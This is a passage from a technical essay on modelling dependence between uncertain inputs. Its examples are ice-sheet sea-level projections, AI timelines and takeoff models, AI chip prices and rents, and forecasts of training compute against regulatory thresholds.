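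Kurowicka and colleagues later reanalysed the answers for 5 °C in 2100. Their figures exclude the continuation of the ice loss observed in 2000–2010, which adds about 8 cm:

| Ice-sheet contribution | Independent | With dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58.9 cm | 58.7 cm |
| Median | 48.3 cm | 43.6 cm |
| 95th percentile | 148 cm | 165 cm |
| Chance of more than 2 m | 1% | 4.8% |

Dependence hardly changes the mean, as expected for a sum. The median falls by a tenth and the 95th percentile rises by a ninth, but the chance of more than 2 metres becomes nearly five times as large. A planner could ignore the dependence when designing for a typical outcome, but would need to account for it when designing a barrier to withstand all but the worst 1% of outcomes.

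Weighting the experts equally changed the 95th percentile more than the dependence did. With independent ice sheets, equal weights gave 173 cm instead of 148 cm. The experts also disagreed widely. Among the eight given non-zero weight, the 95th percentile ranged from just under 1 metre to 2.1 metres.

The comparison may also overstate the effect of the experts' answers about dependence. According to the supplement, the procedure for independence in effect draws a new expert for every process, while the procedure with dependence keeps each expert's answers together. Keeping them together would usually widen the result by itself. It cannot explain the whole difference, since dependence raised the 95th percentile for seven of the eight experts individually.

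Another limitation is that the experts judged dependence only for 2100 with 5 °C of warming, but the analysts applied those judgments to every other year and to the cooler scenario. The ice sheets could become more closely linked after 2100 if the same kind of instability set in on both sides of Antarctica.

### How little a shared temperature explains

If warming linked the ice sheets strongly, a forecaster could capture their dependence just by drawing a temperature for each run. Grandey tested this for 2100 under a very-high-emissions scenario, using a vine copula to join published projections for the three ice sheets. Assuming perfectly correlated rather than independent ice sheets can change the 95th percentile of the total by about 50%.

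Grandey then estimated the dependence in three ways. Shared dependence on global temperature produced little correlation, and the result was close to that for independent ice sheets. Collections of ice-sheet model runs and expert judgement both suggested a strong link between East and West Antarctica. Approximating this link simply, by treating the two as perfectly correlated, raises the 95th percentile of the total by about 12%.

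Temperature has a weak effect because the correlation a driver creates depends on how much of each quantity's variance it accounts for. If temperature accounted for 10% of the variance of each ice sheet's contribution, it would create a correlation of only 0.1. In the chip example, demand creates a correlation of 0.56 because it accounts for 56% of the variance of both log budget and log price. An important cause can therefore explain little of the dependence between quantities that vary mostly for other reasons.

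Grandey's finding applies within a single emissions scenario, which limits how much temperatures can differ. A forecaster who was also unsure about emissions would draw from a wider range of temperatures, and the correlation would be stronger.

The 12% is close to the increase that Bamber and colleagues reported. The agreement is encouraging, but glaciologists know the ice-sheet models well, so the two sources could share mistakes. Measurements cannot yet settle the question. *Modelling the dependence between recent changes in polar ice sheets* looks for relationships in records of ice mass from 1992 to 2010, a short period for judging how ice sheets will behave over a century of warming.

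### A single correlation in the *AI 2027* timelines model

AI forecasters have less evidence about dependence than glaciologists do. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would develop a "superhuman coder", a system that could do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast supported *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress.

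One of its two models starts from the date when AI reaches about the level of the best humans on a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between those tasks and real work, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback. Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and forecasters from the company FutureSearch each estimated how long every gap would take to close, in months of progress at the 2024 rate. Lifland's median for working without automatic feedback was 6 months, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 45 months.

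The simulation draws the gap sizes with a positive correlation because the difficulties of achieving the various capabilities are probably correlated. It uses a Gaussian copula, which draws from a multivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.7, converts each draw to a percentile, and takes the gap size at that percentile.

Because the model adds the gaps together, the correlation widens the range for the total. If the six gaps with lognormal distributions were independent, all six would fall below their 10th percentiles in one run in a million. With a correlation of 0.7 between every pair, this happens in about one run in 70. The correlation therefore makes both very early and very late dates more likely.

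A correlation is more reasonable here than independence, because if AI systems generalise well from short tasks to long ones, several gaps should be small at once. But 0.7 is a judgement, and using it for every pair treats closely related gaps the same as distant ones. For example, Lifland and Jurkovic expected managing parallel projects to overlap heavily with handling complex code, while the cost of running a system has more to do with chips and software efficiency. A Gaussian copula also makes it unlikely that all the gaps will be extremely large together, although a fundamental obstacle to progress might have that effect.

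Lifland and Jurkovic ran the model separately for each set of estimates, so no run combined one forecaster's short gaps with another's long ones. FutureSearch gave larger medians than Lifland and Jurkovic for six of the seven gaps. The resulting median dates were 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch.

Errors elsewhere in the model also moved the dates. Lifland's May 2025 revisions delayed the median by 15 months, mainly because they treated diminishing returns to software research better. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a coding bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up its own development along the way. The bug moved the median by about 9 months.

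That month the AI Futures Model replaced the original. Its first version based the forecast date of full coding automation on the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), this date was about three to five years later than the earlier model's, largely because the new model assumed smaller speed-ups to AI research before full automation.

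### A logical limit in Davidson's takeoff model

Quantities can also depend on each other because some combinations are impossible. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. In simplified form, the calculation is a distance divided by a speed:

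takeoff time ≈ effective FLOP gap ÷ average growth of effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software that uses it. The effective FLOP gap is the extra effective compute needed to train AI for all tasks rather than 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, but anything from about one to eight orders of magnitude is plausible.

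The gap cannot exceed the increase in effective compute still needed to reach AI that could do every task. If such AI needed only 1,000 times as much effective compute as the largest training run so far, a gap of 10,000 would be impossible. Each run of the simulation therefore caps the gap according to the training requirement drawn for it. The cap lowers the median sampled gap from about 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and the median takeoff time from about five years to four. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work lowers the median takeoff time further, to about three years.

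A Gaussian copula could not replace this cap. Unless its correlation were perfect, it would still give some probability to impossible pairs, and it would also correlate the gap with the requirement in runs where the limit was irrelevant.

The training requirement also affects the speed. If advanced AI is easy to train, developers will still be using a small fraction of the world's chips when they start to cross the gap, and can scale up quickly by using more chips. A low requirement therefore shortens the distance and raises the speed, which widens the range of takeoff times. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises 10,000 samples of the model's inputs. In Davidson's results, the median is 2.9 years and the 80% interval runs from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

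### Bounds when the dependence is unknown

A forecaster may have no good reason to choose a correlation of 0.7 over 0.2. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, June 2026) extends the bounding approach that Benford and colleagues described to inputs whose distributions are only partly known. It also lets the analyst specify the dependence between some inputs while leaving it open for others.

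The method divides each input's probability scale into slices, for example 20 slices of 5% each. Each slice corresponds to a range of values for that input, and each combination of one slice from every input forms a cell. The method finds the lowest and highest results that the model can produce within each cell. It then needs a probability for each cell.

If the two inputs are independent, each of the 400 cells has a probability of 5% × 5%, or 0.25%. A copula would give some cells more and others less. If the dependence is unknown, the computer searches for the allocation that makes an outcome, such as a loss above $3 million, most likely and the one that makes it least likely. The only restriction is that the probabilities of the cells containing any given slice must still add up to 5%. This is a linear programming problem, which standard software can solve.

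Iskandar applies the method to a decision about how many animals to test in an imported herd. The four uncertain inputs are the infection rate, the cost of an outbreak, and the test's rates of detecting infected animals and clearing healthy ones. The table gives the range for the probability that the expected loss exceeds 3 million:

| Assumption | Probability |
|---|---|
| All four inputs independent | 0–47.7% |
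| Dependence between infection rate and outbreak cost unknown | 0–50.2% |
| Dependence between the herd inputs and the test inputs unknown | 0–52.5% |

The third row keeps the infection rate and outbreak cost independent of each other and assumes a correlation of −0.85 between the two test rates. Leaving the dependence open widens the range by less than five percentage points in any row, but only because the range was already extremely wide. The analysis uses just a minimum, a median and a maximum for the infection rate, and a minimum, a mean and a maximum for the outbreak cost. Small differences between the published ranges also deserve little weight, because the calculations must include some numerical error. A few ranges narrow slightly when Iskandar removes an assumption, which exact bounds cannot do.

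When the inputs have full distributions, unknown dependence costs much more. In the chip example, the probability that the developer can buy more than 10.5 million chips is:

| Assumption about budget and price | Probability |
|---|---|
| Independent | 10% |
| Shared driver, independent once demand is known | 4% |
| Shared driver, remaining dependence unknown | 0–16% |
| All dependence unknown | 0–31% |

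A driver is useful even when it explains only part of the dependence. Modelling demand, for example, roughly halves the upper bound, even if the forecaster knows nothing about the remaining dependence.

The upper bounds are higher than the 9% that a perfect negative correlation between U and V would give, because perfect correlation is not the worst case. The probability is higher when moderately high budgets are paired with prices just low enough to take the number of chips past 10.5 million. Bounds allow for such patterns, however contrived, which makes them safe but often too wide to use.

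They can also require a lot of computation. Twenty inputs with only five slices each would produce about 95 trillion cells, and the computer must search for a minimum and a maximum in every one. Iskandar suggests evaluating a sample of the cells or replacing a slow model with a faster approximation. Decision makers also cannot clearly rank two options whose ranges overlap. One response is to choose the option with the best worst case, which favours caution.

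Partial knowledge makes the range much narrower. If the chip forecaster assumes a Gaussian copula and a remaining correlation between 0 and 0.5, the probability of more than 10.5 million chips is between 2% and 4%. Most of the reduction from 0–16% comes from ruling out negative and contrived dependence, so establishing the direction of the link helps the forecaster more than measuring its exact strength.

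## Forecasting hardware prices

The running example used a distribution for "the price of one chip", but that phrase can refer to at least four quantities. The purchase price is what a buyer pays for the chip alone. The server cost adds the chip's share of the processors, cables and switches around it. The rental price is what a customer pays a cloud company to use the chip for an hour. Price-performance is the computing speed a dollar buys, a ratio that forecasters often treat as a price. The same driver can move these quantities by different amounts or in opposite directions, so a forecaster has to choose one before asking experts for percentiles.

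### Four kinds of hardware price

Epoch AI estimates that an H100 chip cost about $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Most AI chips have no list price, so these are representative figures for prices that vary with the customer and order size.

Epoch AI estimates the server cost per chip by dividing the price of Nvidia's eight-chip DGX server by eight. Cottier and colleagues compared DGX prices with single-chip prices for three older generations and found that the server price per chip was 1.54 to 1.69 times the price of the chip alone. Networking between servers multiplies the cost by another 1.23. With their average server factor of 1.64, a $30,000 chip costs about $60,500 as part of a working cluster. If the hardware budget in the running example has to cover servers and networking, dividing it by the chip-only price gives about twice as many chips as the developer could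 install.

Buying hardware also costs much more than using it for one training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, but that the training run itself cost only about $40 million in hardware depreciation and electricity. The developer could use the same chips for other work afterwards.

Rental prices have their own history. The price table in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the middle half of prices for renting an H100 on what appears to be a one-year contract. The range was $2.65–3.30 an hour in the second half of 2023, $1.45–1.95 in October 2025 and $2.10–2.70 in April 2026. Using the midpoints of these ranges, the measures moved as follows:

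| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| H100 purchase price | 2023 to 2025 | −13% |
| H100 contract rent | Late 2023 to October 2025 | −43% |
| H100 contract rent | October 2025 to April 2026 | +41% |
| Average price-performance of AI chips sold | 2024 to 2025 | +91% |

A forecaster could easily go wrong by using the price-performance of new chips to predict rents for old ones. Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of newly bought chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023. If old chips had to match the value of new ones, the rent for an H100 would fall by a third each year, and the October 2025 midpoint of $1.70 would have dropped to about $1.39 by April. The actual April midpoint was $2.40, 72% above that prediction. Rents for old chips can rise even while new chips offer much better value, because a customer who cannot get a new chip will pay for an old one.

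Even two measures of rent can disagree. SemiAnalysis's composite index, which blends contract and spot prices, stayed between $2.80 and $2.84 from October 2025 to March 2026, while the contract midpoint rose by 38%. On-demand H100s sold out in February, and an advertised price is not very informative when nobody can rent at it. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that the median advertised rate in mid-October 2026 was $3.53, almost 30% more than the $2.74 transaction index.

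Rental markets also exclude much of the world's hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. These companies use many of their chips themselves. When rents rise, a developer that owns its hardware could earn more by renting it out, but the amount it paid for the chips stays the same.

### The hardware inputs in Epoch AI's 2025 report

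Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes a projection of price-performance among the inputs to its model. It starts from the H100, which it places in July 2023 to allow for the delay between a chip's release and the publication of models trained on it:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Cost per chip, with server and networking | $24,000–48,000 |
| Peak speed | 0.99–1.98 × 10^15 FLOP per second |
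| Utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved | 20–60% |
| Annual growth in performance | 1.3- to 1.6-fold |
| Annual growth in price | 1.0- to 1.2-fold |

Dividing the midpoint of performance growth, 1.44, by the midpoint of price growth, 1.10, gives price-performance growth of about 1.3-fold a year, which is also the report's median. The midpoints are geometric, as for a lognormal distribution.

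The starting cost looks too low. The low end of its range, $24,000 for a chip with its server and network, is less than the $30,000 that Epoch AI now gives for the chip alone in 2023. A published cost breakdown of an H100 server implies a server factor of about 1.4, lower than for older chips. Even with that factor, a $30,000 chip costs about $52,000 in a cluster, which is above the top of the range. Large buyers may have negotiated discounts, but if $52,000 is right, the model's median of about $34,000 overestimates the computing each dollar buys by a factor of 1.5. The error would affect every later year in the same proportion, so it wouldn't change the growth rate.

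Several of the inputs probably depend on each other. Peak speed doubles when a chip calculates with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which accounts for the range in the table. Epoch AI points out that its starting point could represent 16-bit training at 50% utilisation or 8-bit training at 25%, which give the same actual speed. If faster formats usually come with lower utilisation, drawing the two inputs independently exaggerates the spread. Some runs will then combine 8-bit arithmetic with 60% utilisation, which is six times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic at 20%.

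Growth in performance and growth in price may also share a driver. Suppose that the ranges in the table are 80% intervals, that the distributions are lognormal and that each run applies one pair of growth rates from July 2023 to July 2030. The median gain in price-performance over those seven years is 6.9-fold, and the interval around it depends on the correlation between the two rates:

| Correlation between growth in performance and growth in price | 80% interval for the gain in price-performance |
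|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5- to 14-fold |
| 0 | 2.6- to 18-fold |
| −0.5 | 2.1- to 22-fold |

A positive correlation between price and performance makes sense if designers keep building larger, more elaborate chips that cost more and do more, but a negative one makes sense if supply problems both raise prices and delay better chips. The historical trends behind the ranges do not show which effect will matter more by 2030.

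The report acknowledges that its model leaves out a further link. High investment in AI might lead companies to work harder to improve hardware, and rapid improvements might shorten training runs by making older hardware less attractive. Epoch AI found that hardware had little effect on its projected number of models because its uncertainty about investment was much wider. A forecaster estimating how much computing a given budget will buy cannot rely on that result, since fixing the budget removes the largest source of uncertainty.

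### An earlier simulation of hardware costs

Cottier and colleagues had already simulated uncertainty about hardware costs in their 2024 paper, although they were estimating past costs rather than forecasting. They drew most inputs from lognormal distributions but used normal distributions for utilisation and for the rate at which hardware loses value. For the ratio of server cost to chip cost, they chose a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.1, deliberately wider than the range they had observed.

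The simulation produced these 90% intervals, as multiples of the central estimate:

| Cost | Nvidia and similar chips | Google's TPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the hardware | 0.5–2 | 0.2–4 |
| Hardware value and energy used in training | 0.3–4 | 0.2–5 |

The most important inputs to the cost of training on ordinary chips were the price per chip, uncertain by a factor of two, and the number of chip-hours, uncertain by a factor of three. Together they give a factor of about 3.7 if their errors are independent, which is close to the simulated result, and a factor of six if they always err in the same direction. The paper describes no correlations between inputs, but independence is plausible for these two because a mistaken price quote has little to do with a mistaken estimate of how long a model trained.

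The estimates for Google's TPUs are wider because Google had never sold them, so they had no market price. Cottier and colleagues calculated that a fourth-generation TPU might cost about $2,200 to manufacture and that a chip of similar performance would sell for about $12,100. They used the geometric mean of the two, $5,176. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about whether to use the manufacturing cost or the selling price.

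The same problem complicates the paper's check against reported costs. Meta reported spending $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million, on its language model OPT-175B. The estimate based on cloud rents was $1.5 million, and the one based on the hardware's loss of value was $0.7 million. The reported cost is 2.8 times the lower estimate, which is within the simulated range. Across all the models, costs based on rents were about twice those based on owning the hardware.

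The two methods gave much closer estimates of growth, with costs rising 2.5-fold a year using rental prices and 2.4-fold using owned hardware. An error that multiplies every model's cost by the same amount cancels out of the growth rate, as the shared denominator did in Tadepalli's comparison. Errors that affect only some models can still change the growth rate. When Cottier and colleagues left out models trained on TPUs, estimated growth rose to about 3-fold a year.

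### A physical limit on chip performance

Both of these exercises take past improvements in hardware as their guide. In 2022, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* asked when one source of improvement, smaller transistors, would run out. GPUs are the type of chip that includes the H100. Using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that two features explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of their speed:

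log₁₀(FLOP per second) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(number of cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nanometres)

Cores are units that calculate in parallel. Process size is the manufacturers' label for a generation of chipmaking technology, and Epoch AI used it as a stand-in for transistor size. According to the formula, doubling the number of cores makes a GPU 1.9 times as fast, and halving the process size makes it 1.3 times as fast.

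The model extends past trends in transistor size and number of cores until each reaches a limit. Transistors cannot shrink much below 0.7 nanometres, roughly the scale of a silicon atom, and practical problems may stop them earlier. The simulation draws this limit from a distribution with a median of 1.5 nanometres. After that, manufacturers can still add cores by using fewer transistors per core, until they reach a second limit, also drawn at random. In each of the 1,000 simulated paths, performance therefore grows more slowly after the first limit and stops growing after the second. The median dates are 2030 for the first limit and 2033 for the second, and performance levels off at between 10^14 and 10^15 FLOP per second.

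Epoch AI wanted to forecast performance per dollar but found it hard to estimate how prices would change. Physics limits how small a transistor can be, but it doesn't determine how much profit a chip designer can earn or how many factories will compete to make the chip.

The report gives a figure of 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. However, one GPU would perform that many FLOP in total over three years, so the calculation seems to omit the GPU's price. For a GPU that cost $10,000, the figure would be about 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP per dollar.

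The performance ceiling also applies only to 32-bit arithmetic done without tensor cores, the specialised circuits that do most of the calculations in AI training. With tensor cores and 16-bit numbers, an H100 can already perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, the top of Epoch AI's model's range for the 2030s. Designers can therefore keep improving the performance that AI developers pay for even as general-purpose speed approaches a limit. The model also excludes gains from stacking circuits in three dimensions.

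### What moves prices and performance

Four causes seem most likely to affect hardware prices through 2030. The table gives the probable direction of each effect over a year or two:

| Driver | Purchase price | Rental price | Performance of new chips | Price-performance of new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger demand for AI | Up | Up, probably by more | Little change at first | Down |
| Tighter supply of manufacturing or memory | Up | Up | Down or delayed | Down |
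| Higher margins for chip designers | Up | Up if owners pass on the cost | Little change at first | Down |
| Faster technical progress | Up for new chips, down for old | Down for old chips, unless demand grows | Up | Up |

**Demand.** Spending on computing has been growing faster than the supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, while world AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year measured. These spending figures cover only two developers and would rise with prices even if the developers used no more chips, but the comparison is consistent with buyers competing for limited supply.

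Demand has so far had less effect on Nvidia's prices than on rents. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose only from 73.4% to 74.8%. If production costs were unchanged, that would mean prices rose about 6%.

Nvidia appears to ration chips partly through delivery dates. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company charges its customers the same prices, according to *直击英伟达财报电话会* (王 and 谭, 2026), a report on its November earnings call. She said that before scheduling a delivery, Nvidia checks that the data centre can receive the equipment and that the project has funding. A developer with more money may therefore still have to wait for a building or a power connection.

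In the running example, this would weaken the link between budgets and prices. If the coefficient on demand in the chip price equation were 0.1 instead of 0.3, and the price kept the same overall spread, the 80% interval for the number of chips would widen from 1.4–7.8 million to 1.2–9.6 million. The top of that range might be unattainable, because a developer in a boom could have enough money for 9 million chips but be unable to get them. Each run should therefore use the smaller of the number of chips the budget can buy and the number suppliers can deliver. Like the cap in Davidson's takeoff model, this limit creates dependence that a correlation cannot reproduce.

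Nvidia's purchase commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, and 王 and 谭 report that most of the increase was to buy memory over several years. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that Nvidia revised its pricing strategy for its 2028 financial year, which begins in early 2027, because of rising costs.

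The effect of higher production costs on chip prices depends on how Nvidia sets its margin. At a gross margin of 74.8%, production costs make up about a quarter of the price. If those costs rose by 20%, the price would also rise by 20% if Nvidia kept the same percentage margin, but by about 5% if it kept the same dollar profit per chip. A forecaster who asks experts about memory costs also needs to ask how much of any increase the chip designer will pass on.

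A memory shortage could also reduce GPU performance. Epoch AI's 2022 model classified memory size and bandwidth as secondary features, because too little of either limits a GPU's speed, while extra memory beyond a certain point does not help. A designer that had to use less memory might therefore sell a chip that was slower and more expensive than planned. This would create the negative correlation between performance and price that widened the seven-year projection.

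The price of hardware equals its production cost divided by one minus the designer's gross margin. If Nvidia's gross margin fell from 74.8% to 65% with no change in costs, its prices would fall by 28%. Stronger competition from Google, Amazon or AMD could lower prices this way without any advance in technology.

Differences in margins already distort comparisons between chips. In Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, Nvidia's GB300 delivers 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times. But the TPU figure is based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300 figure is based on what Nvidia charges customers. If Google sold the v6e at a gross margin of 75%, it would deliver about 1.5 times the H100's performance per dollar, less than the GB300.

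If Google and Amazon make a growing share of the world's AI chips for their own use, average price-performance will rise because those companies avoid paying Nvidia's margin. A developer that can buy only from Nvidia will not get that benefit.

**Technical progress.** Better technology usually makes new chips more expensive but better value. After inflation, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016, but delivers about 200 times the performance, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Over nine years, that is annual growth of about 21% in price, 80% in performance and 49% in price-performance. The growth in performance is above the range of 30% to 60% a year in Epoch AI's 2025 inputs, even after adjusting for the numerical precision of the chips' calculations.

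Technical progress should reduce the rent for older chips by giving customers a better alternative. But it can also increase demand by making AI cheaper to use. Kress said that the price of a token, the small unit of text by which companies charge for AI models, had fallen by almost 60% since May 2026. Weekly use on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, had grown 3.5-fold in three months. Kress said the extra use had raised demand for computing. Nvidia has an interest in that explanation, and new capabilities probably also attracted customers. Still, the example shows why a forecaster should not assume that progress and demand are independent.

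### Did prices follow smooth trends?

Price-performance has improved unevenly, although forecasts often apply one growth rate to every year. Epoch AI calculates it for each quarter by dividing the combined performance of all AI chips sold by the amount buyers spent on them. Growth averaged 49% a year, but it was only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, after which price-performance roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300.

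The jumps come partly from the method. Except for the H100, Epoch AI gives each chip one price for its whole time on the market, so a chip's price-performance changes only through the inflation adjustment. Nearly all the measured growth therefore comes from buyers moving to different chips. Discounts on older chips might have made actual progress smoother, while scarcity premiums might have made it more uneven.

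Over the whole period, the 1.3-fold median in the 2025 inputs was too low, since the 90% interval for the observed trend is 36% to 66% a year. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the observed trend covers chips without their servers, includes all the major designers and adjusts for inflation. It also spans only one change of Nvidia product generation. A forecaster who used only data from mid-2024 onwards, when buyers were switching to Blackwell chips, would have found much faster growth.

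The supply of new chips has also been uneven. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6-fold in 2023 and is now growing 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown but could not rule out chance or a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Rubin brought in almost $20 billion in the next quarter. Over the same summer, Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs, increased its shipments of them by about 65%, and the computing power of those shipments doubled.

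Rents departed furthest from a smooth decline. After falling for about two years, they rose sharply in 2026, a change that SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes as surge pricing. The increases affected both old and new chips:

- The rent for a B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks in March and April, according to Tunguz, who used an index from the company Ornn.
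- Nebius, a cloud company, raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% on 1 October, as Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, reported.
- By November, some customers were renewing contracts for chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original rent, and rents for the B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch, according to Kress.

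The last two figures come from Nvidia, and "up to twice" describes the most extreme renewals. Even so, several sources show the same trend, which contradicts a common assumption about depreciation. Cottier and colleagues depreciated hardware by about 28% a year, in line with past improvements in price-performance. That may still be a reasonable long-run average, but in 2026 the owner of an H100 could earn more from it than a year earlier.

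Epoch AI's purchase-price series ends in 2025, so it does not yet show whether the 2026 shortage interrupted the trend in price-performance. Nvidia's stable margin suggests that it did not raise prices as much as rents rose. Buyers whose orders Nvidia could fill may therefore have kept most of the benefit of better chips, while those who had to rent lost much of it.

A simulation can allow for these patterns by replacing the single growth rate with two kinds of event. One is the arrival of a new generation of chips, whose date and performance gain are both uncertain. The other is a shortage, which is more likely when demand is strong and raises rental prices much more than purchase prices. Both would be shared drivers of the prices they affect.

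During the shortage in April 2026, H100 rents were about 1.7 times what the price-performance trend implied. If a forecaster gave a shortage of that size an even chance of occurring in 2030, it would add about 0.075 to the variance of log rent, which is nearly half of the total variance of 0.16 that the running example gives the chip price. A forecaster who fitted a smooth trend to rents between 2023 and late 2025 would have seen only falling prices and had no data from which to estimate the effect of a shortage.

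## Forecasting training compute

To turn price-performance into a forecast of training compute, a forecaster also needs to know how much developers will spend on hardware and how long they will use it. These forecasts matter to governments because some regulate AI models according to training compute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In April and May 2025, two research teams forecast how many models would pass such thresholds, and evidence from 2026 allows a partial check of both forecasts.

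### Two formulas for the same quantity

The usual formula starts from money:

training compute = hardware investment × price-performance × utilisation × duration

Suppose a developer spends $200 billion on one cluster, the figure for 2030 in the median scenario of Epoch AI's 2025 report. The report's hardware inputs imply about 4.1 × 10^10 FLOP per second per dollar in 2023 and 6.9 times as much by mid-2030, or 2.8 × 10^11. The midpoint for utilisation is 35%. For duration, it is about 165 days, or 1.4 × 10^7 seconds. The calculation is:

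$200 billion × 2.8 × 10^11 FLOP per second per dollar = 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP per second

5.6 × 10^22 FLOP per second × 0.35 × 1.4 × 10^7 seconds = 2.8 × 10^29 FLOP

The dollars cancel in the first line and the seconds in the second. The result is about 560 times the compute of Grok 4.

The other formula starts from chips:

training compute = speed of all the world's AI chips × developer's share of them × share of the developer's chips in the run × utilisation × duration

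Suppose the world's AI chips in 2030 have the combined speed of 500 million H100s, which is 5 × 10^23 FLOP per second. If a developer had 20% of that capacity and used half of its share for one run, the run would reach about 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP with the same utilisation and duration. These inputs are illustrative, chosen to give a similar answer.

Both formulas count the operations of the same chips, but they require different assumptions about dependence. Suppose competition cut Nvidia's margin enough to lower its prices by 28%, as in the earlier example. In the investment formula, price-performance rises by 39%, so a fixed budget buys 39% more compute. But if factories are already making all the chips they can, developers as a group would get the same number of chips and spend 28% less on them. A simulation that drew margins and investment independently would not lower investment to match,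 so it would count more chips than the factories could make.

Prices do not appear in the chip-output formula, so margins matter only if they change how many chips factories make or who gets them. Other drivers also act on different inputs in the two formulas:

| Driver | Investment formula | Chip-output formula |
|---|---|---|
| Higher margins for chip designers | Lower price-performance, and higher spending if buyers still want the same chips | Little direct effect |
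| Stronger demand for AI | Higher investment, lower price-performance | More chips after a delay, but a smaller share for training if developers need chips to serve users |
| Tighter supply of memory or manufacturing | Lower price-performance | Fewer chips, possibly with a larger share for the richest developers |

The investment formula suits a developer too small to affect the market. For the largest developers, the supply of chips becomes more important as their share of it rises. Epoch AI argues that with spending on AI infrastructure already approaching $1 trillion a year, speeding up production enough to sustain past growth would require dramatic economic changes.

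### Epoch AI's three scenarios

Epoch AI's 2025 report uses the investment formula to estimate the largest training run in each year. It then estimates how many other notable models developers will train and how large they will be. Notable models include those that are state of the art, widely used or highly cited. The six inputs are:

- investment in the largest training run, counting chips, servers and networking
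- hardware price-performance, including utilisation
- the duration of the largest run
- the number of notable models each year
- the number of models near the frontier, meaning those with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute
- the distribution of compute across models.

The first three inputs determine the size of the largest training run. The simulation then reshapes the historical distribution of model sizes relative to the largest run to match the assumed number of models near the frontier. It draws the year's models from that distribution and counts those above each threshold. It does not separately count models made by further training another model.

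Three of the inputs vary between scenarios. The last column gives the total number of models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030:

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Notable models in 2030 | Models near the frontier in 2030 | Total above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

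In the conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters they are already building, but disappointing progress stops them from building larger ones. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to earn trillions of dollars within a decade.

In effect, the scenarios treat the commercial success of AI as a shared driver of all three inputs, with three possible values. They include no probabilities for these values. Each scenario's 80% intervals cover uncertainty about price-performance, duration and the distribution of compute, but not about investment.

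The three inputs are also unlikely to all be extreme at once. Epoch AI acknowledged that low investment and few frontier models would not necessarily occur together, but combined them to get the lowest plausible count. If the conservative values were 10th percentiles and the inputs were independent, all three would be that low in only one run in a thousand. A strong shared driver would make the combination more common, but calculating how much would require an estimate of the driver's strength.

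The largest cluster differs 33-fold between the conservative and aggressive scenarios, but the number of models above 10^26 FLOP differs only about 9-fold. Training with 10^26 FLOP would be ordinary by 2030, so the count would depend more on how many models developers train than on the size of the largest. Investment matters more at higher thresholds. The first model above 10^28 FLOP appears in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median one and 2029 in the conservative one.

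### The staff forecasts

On 24 March 2025, thirteen members of Epoch AI's staff forecast investment in the largest training run in 2028 and the number of models near the frontier in 2027. They gave a median and 10th and 90th percentiles for each. The forecasts helped inform the choice of scenarios, whose paths roughly intersect the average staff forecast, but the simulation did not draw from the staff's distributions.

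That agreement only weakly supports the scenarios, because the forecasts had already influenced them. The 13 forecasters also worked at the same institute and probably relied on much of the same data. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the group would provide about as much information as 1.9 independent experts.

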